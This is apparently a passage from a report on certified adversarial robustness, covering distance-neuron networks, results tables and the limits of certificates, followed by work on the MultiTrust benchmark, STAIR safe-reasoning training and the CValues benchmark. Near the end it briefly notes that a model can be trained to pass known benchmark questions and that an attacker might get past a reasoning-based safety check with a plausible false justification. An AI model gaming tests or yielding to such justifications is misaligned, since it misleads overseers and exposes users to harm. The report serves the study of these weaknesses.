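Adversarial examples are slightly altered inputs that make a model fail, though they often look identical to the originals. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the research to two groups that found the problem independently in 2013 and 2014. One group suggested that models fail on these inputs because each layer of a neural network can amplify a small change in its input, and the effect may become very large over many layers.

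Random noise of the same size as an attacker's changes rarely does much harm, so a model can pass ordinary tests and still be easy to attack. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. This often helps a lot, but developers can only confirm that the model resists attacks someone has tried. Researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that later failed against stronger attacks.

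Certified robustness is a guarantee that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the model's answer. Checking this exactly for a conventional network is NP-complete, so in practice the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size. One response is to design a network that is easy to check.

### Wang's distance neurons

Wang's group did this in 2021. A conventional neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, with Wang as last author, replaced the sum with a distance:

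*u*(*x*) = maxᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ| + *b*

The neuron takes the largest of the differences |*x*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ| between its inputs and weights, then adds a constant *b*. If an attacker changes every input by at most *e*, each difference changes by at most *e*, and so does the largest. Because *b* is fixed, the neuron's output also changes by at most *e*.

The first layer's outputs are the second layer's inputs, so those inputs also change by at most *e*. The same argument applies to every later layer, so each of the network's final scores changes by at most *e*, however many layers there are.

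A conventional neuron has no such built-in limit. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives it 3,072 inputs. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, changing each input by 8/255 (about 3% of the full brightness range) can move the weighted sum by 9.6. The same change can move a distance neuron's output by at most about 0.03.

The network picks the class with the highest score. In the worst case, an attack lowers the top class's score by *e* and raises the runner-up's by *e*, so a lead of *m* shrinks to *m* − 2*e*. The network's choice can't change as long as *e* is below *m*/2.

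For example, suppose "cat" scores −1.0 and "dog" scores −1.2, a lead of 0.2. The scores are negative because a smaller distance means a better match. The answer is safe for any *e* below 0.1. At *e* = 0.09, "cat" could fall to −1.09 and "dog" could rise to −1.11, so "cat" still wins. At *e* = 0.11, they could reach −1.11 and −1.09, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even then, a successful attack may not exist, because it may be impossible to move both scores that far in the wrong directions at once.

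Checking an image this way takes a single run of the network. The restriction on the neurons also limits the network less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues prove that distance nets can approximate, as closely as desired, any function whose output never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, and finding them turned out to be the hard part.

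Training is difficult because only the input with the largest difference affects a neuron's output, so each training step gives information about very few weights. In a direct attempt, fewer than 1% of the weights changed in a full pass through the training data. The group therefore began with a smoother distance, (Σ|*x*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*), to which every input contributes. They started at *p* = 8, raised *p* gradually to 1,000, and used the true maximum for the last stage. The last stage matters for the guarantee because at *p* = 8, changing 3,072 inputs by *e* can move a neuron's output by about 2.7*e*, and later layers could amplify the change further.

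### How accurate the networks were

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed changes of up to 8/255 to each input. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly under any change up to that size.

The distance net classified 56.80% of the unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 33.30%. Without the smoothing or two smaller changes to the training, certified accuracy was 7.02%. Smoothing alone raised it to 32.56%.

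The pure distance net fell just short of the best earlier method's 33.38%, but a hybrid reached 35.42%. The hybrid feeds the distance net's outputs into a small conventional network, which needs a different check, called interval bound propagation. This method calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could take if the inputs changed by up to *e*, then compares the correct class's lowest possible score with the highest possible scores of the others. It is quick, but its ranges can be too wide. For example, if *a* lies between 0 and 1, the method may calculate a range of −1 to 1 for *a* − *a*, which is always 0.

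The hybrid had a guarantee for only 35.4% of the images. It got 49.2% wrong when they were unaltered, and a standard attack changed its answer on another 13.7%. For the remaining 1.6%, the attack failed, but the check could not prove that every attack would fail.

The hybrid did much better on easier images, with a certified accuracy of 93.09% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, even with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, its certified accuracy was 16.31% for changes of up to 1/255. The previous best was slightly lower, at 15.86%, and came from a model that needed about 33 times as much computation.

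### What has overtaken them

Later in 2021, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, again with Wang as last author) reported 40.06% on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of network and better training. That figure may be hard to reproduce. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trained distance nets themselves for *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* and got 34.25%, or 37.53% after adding a million computer-generated images.

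*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced SortNet, a more general design that includes distance nets. SortNet reached 40.39%, which Altstidl and colleagues raised to 41.78% with ten million generated images.

More recent work has mostly returned to conventional networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, a method that first trains a "teacher" network on adversarial examples. It then trains a "student" network to produce the same outputs on altered images as the teacher produces on the originals. Training the student also includes a penalty based on interval bound propagation, which makes the student easier to certify.

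The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method (2020) | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| Distance net alone (2021) | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Distance net with conventional layers (2021) | 50.80% | 35.42% |
| SortNet (2022) | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| SortNet with generated images (2023) | 54.75% | 41.78% |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 53.69% | 35.84% |

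SortNet is still ahead here, but AD-CERT does better when the permitted changes are smaller. AD-CERT certifies 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with SortNet's 56.94%, and 28.19% on TinyImageNet at 1/255, compared with 18.18%. Wang's approach has therefore remained most competitive against larger changes. De Palma (2026) suspects in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that conventional networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

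All of these methods substantially reduce accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, the teacher that Melis and colleagues used classified 73.55% of unaltered images correctly, about 20 percentage points more than its student. It also resisted attacks on 41.99% of images, compared with 36.69% for the student. But with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, their verification software could not prove the teacher safe on any of the first ten images. Someone who wants a model that resists attacks but doesn't need proof might reasonably choose the teacher.

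Extra data can narrow the gap, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best uncertified model they describe was trained on 300 million generated images and resists attacks on 74% of the images it is tested on.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a distance net confidently mistakes a lorry for a car, the same calculation guarantees that it will make the same mistake when the image changes slightly. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the testers know the right answers, but a user who sees only a prediction and its certificate can't rule them out.

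The guarantee also covers only changes of up to 8/255 to each input. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change many inputs by far more than that, although a person would hardly notice. The guarantee does not help with the new classes and failing sensors that Zhou Zhihua discusses in his article on open environments.

Software errors are another risk. The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. Brau and colleagues describe a check of another certified design, GloRo, in which the software reported a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a given size of change, even though adversarial examples existed within that size. One danger they identify is that such designs can underestimate how much the network amplifies changes, which makes the guaranteed distance too large. A distance net avoids that estimate because the limit follows from the form of its neurons,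 but rounding errors could still affect it.

The method is hard to apply to large language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so there is no fixed limit on how much they can amplify a change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind these models, with guarantees as large as those for conventional image networks. Some researchers have certified text classifiers against a limited number of character edits, but those guarantees don't cover an attacker who rewords a whole request.

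Wang's 2021 work had support from China's National Key R&D Program, a Guangdong provincial programme, a Beijing science fund, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a joint fund of Peking University and Baidu. The first paper's other authors included researchers at Princeton University and Microsoft Research. Its acknowledgements mention neither the CCF nor the committee.

### Zhu's work on large models

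Zhu's group also studies adversarial examples. In a project description, Tsinghua University (2026) calls research on attacks and defences a foundation for robust AI. The group now studies a wider set of failures in models that handle language and images.

In *MultiTrust* (2024), Zhang, Huang and colleagues, with Zhu as last author, built a benchmark for models that accept both text and images. They tested 21 models on truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). Open-source models were less trustworthy than proprietary ones, even where their general abilities had improved. This ranking is now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced most of those models.

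The benchmark's design may remain useful longer than its rankings. It tests for risks that images introduce and for changes in how a model handles text-only tasks. For instance, a tester could ask the same question with and without an irrelevant picture, and see whether the picture makes a harmful answer more likely. The study found that adding images made models less trustworthy. Developers who add vision to a language model that has already passed its safety tests may therefore need to repeat the text-only tests too.

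*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which presents an extended version called MultiTrust-X, defines the five aspects by a model's behaviour. Privacy, for example, includes noticing that an answer could disclose personal data and refusing unauthorised requests for it. Robustness covers natural changes in the data as well as deliberate attacks, so it is much broader than the property Wang's group certifies. The list leaves out explainability and accountability, which are part of the usual Chinese definition of trustworthy AI. Accountability depends on the company running a model, so questioning the model could hardly measure it.

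A benchmark also can't guarantee that a model is safe. Even if the model answers 1,000 test questions safely, an attacker can still look for other questions that it answers unsafely, and a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them.

Zhu's group has also tried to make models safer through training. *STAIR* (2025) teaches a language model to reason about a request before answering it. The model analyses the request, plans its approach and then reasons in steps. If it detects a risk at any point, it immediately considers whether the request is safe. It then gives a final answer separate from the reasoning, either a short refusal if the request is unsafe or a useful response if it is safe.

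Reasoning could help with requests that look harmless at first. A few steps into the plan, a request for a story may turn out to require working instructions for something dangerous. A model that decides based only on the opening words would probably miss this. Reasoning may also reduce needless refusals, since a question about poisons could come from a worried parent.

However, the extra reasoning takes time and computing power, even for the many requests that are plainly harmless. The reasoning may also contain dangerous details, so developers may need to hide or filter it. An attacker might supply a false but plausible justification that the model accepts. Unlike a distance net's margin, reasoning that looks careful doesn't limit what the model will do when the request changes.

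The group has continued this line of research. The references in *RAPO* (2026), another paper on safe reasoning, list Zhu as last author of both STAIR and a later paper on correcting unsafe reasoning in models that reason at length.

MultiTrust was written by researchers at Tsinghua, Beihang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Pazhou Lab and the company RealAI, which Zhu lists as a second affiliation. Neither the CCF nor the committee is listed as an affiliation. It is unclear who funded MultiTrust or STAIR.

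### Sang's work on values

Sang's connection to AI safety is harder to assess. The references in *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) list him as a co-author of CValues, a benchmark that measures the values of Chinese large language models "from safety to responsibility". The distinction between safety and responsibility is useful because a model can avoid harmful answers and still be irresponsible, for example by politely giving someone in debt very bad financial advice.

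Sang is listed ninth among more than ten authors on CValues, so the paper is weaker evidence of his research priorities than the 2021 papers are of Wang's. Yu Jian was the committee's director when he and Sang wrote their 2023 paper on ChatGPT, but they work at the same university, which is enough to explain the collaboration without the committee's involvement. It's unclear who funded CValues, or whether Sang has published a safety study of his own since 2025.
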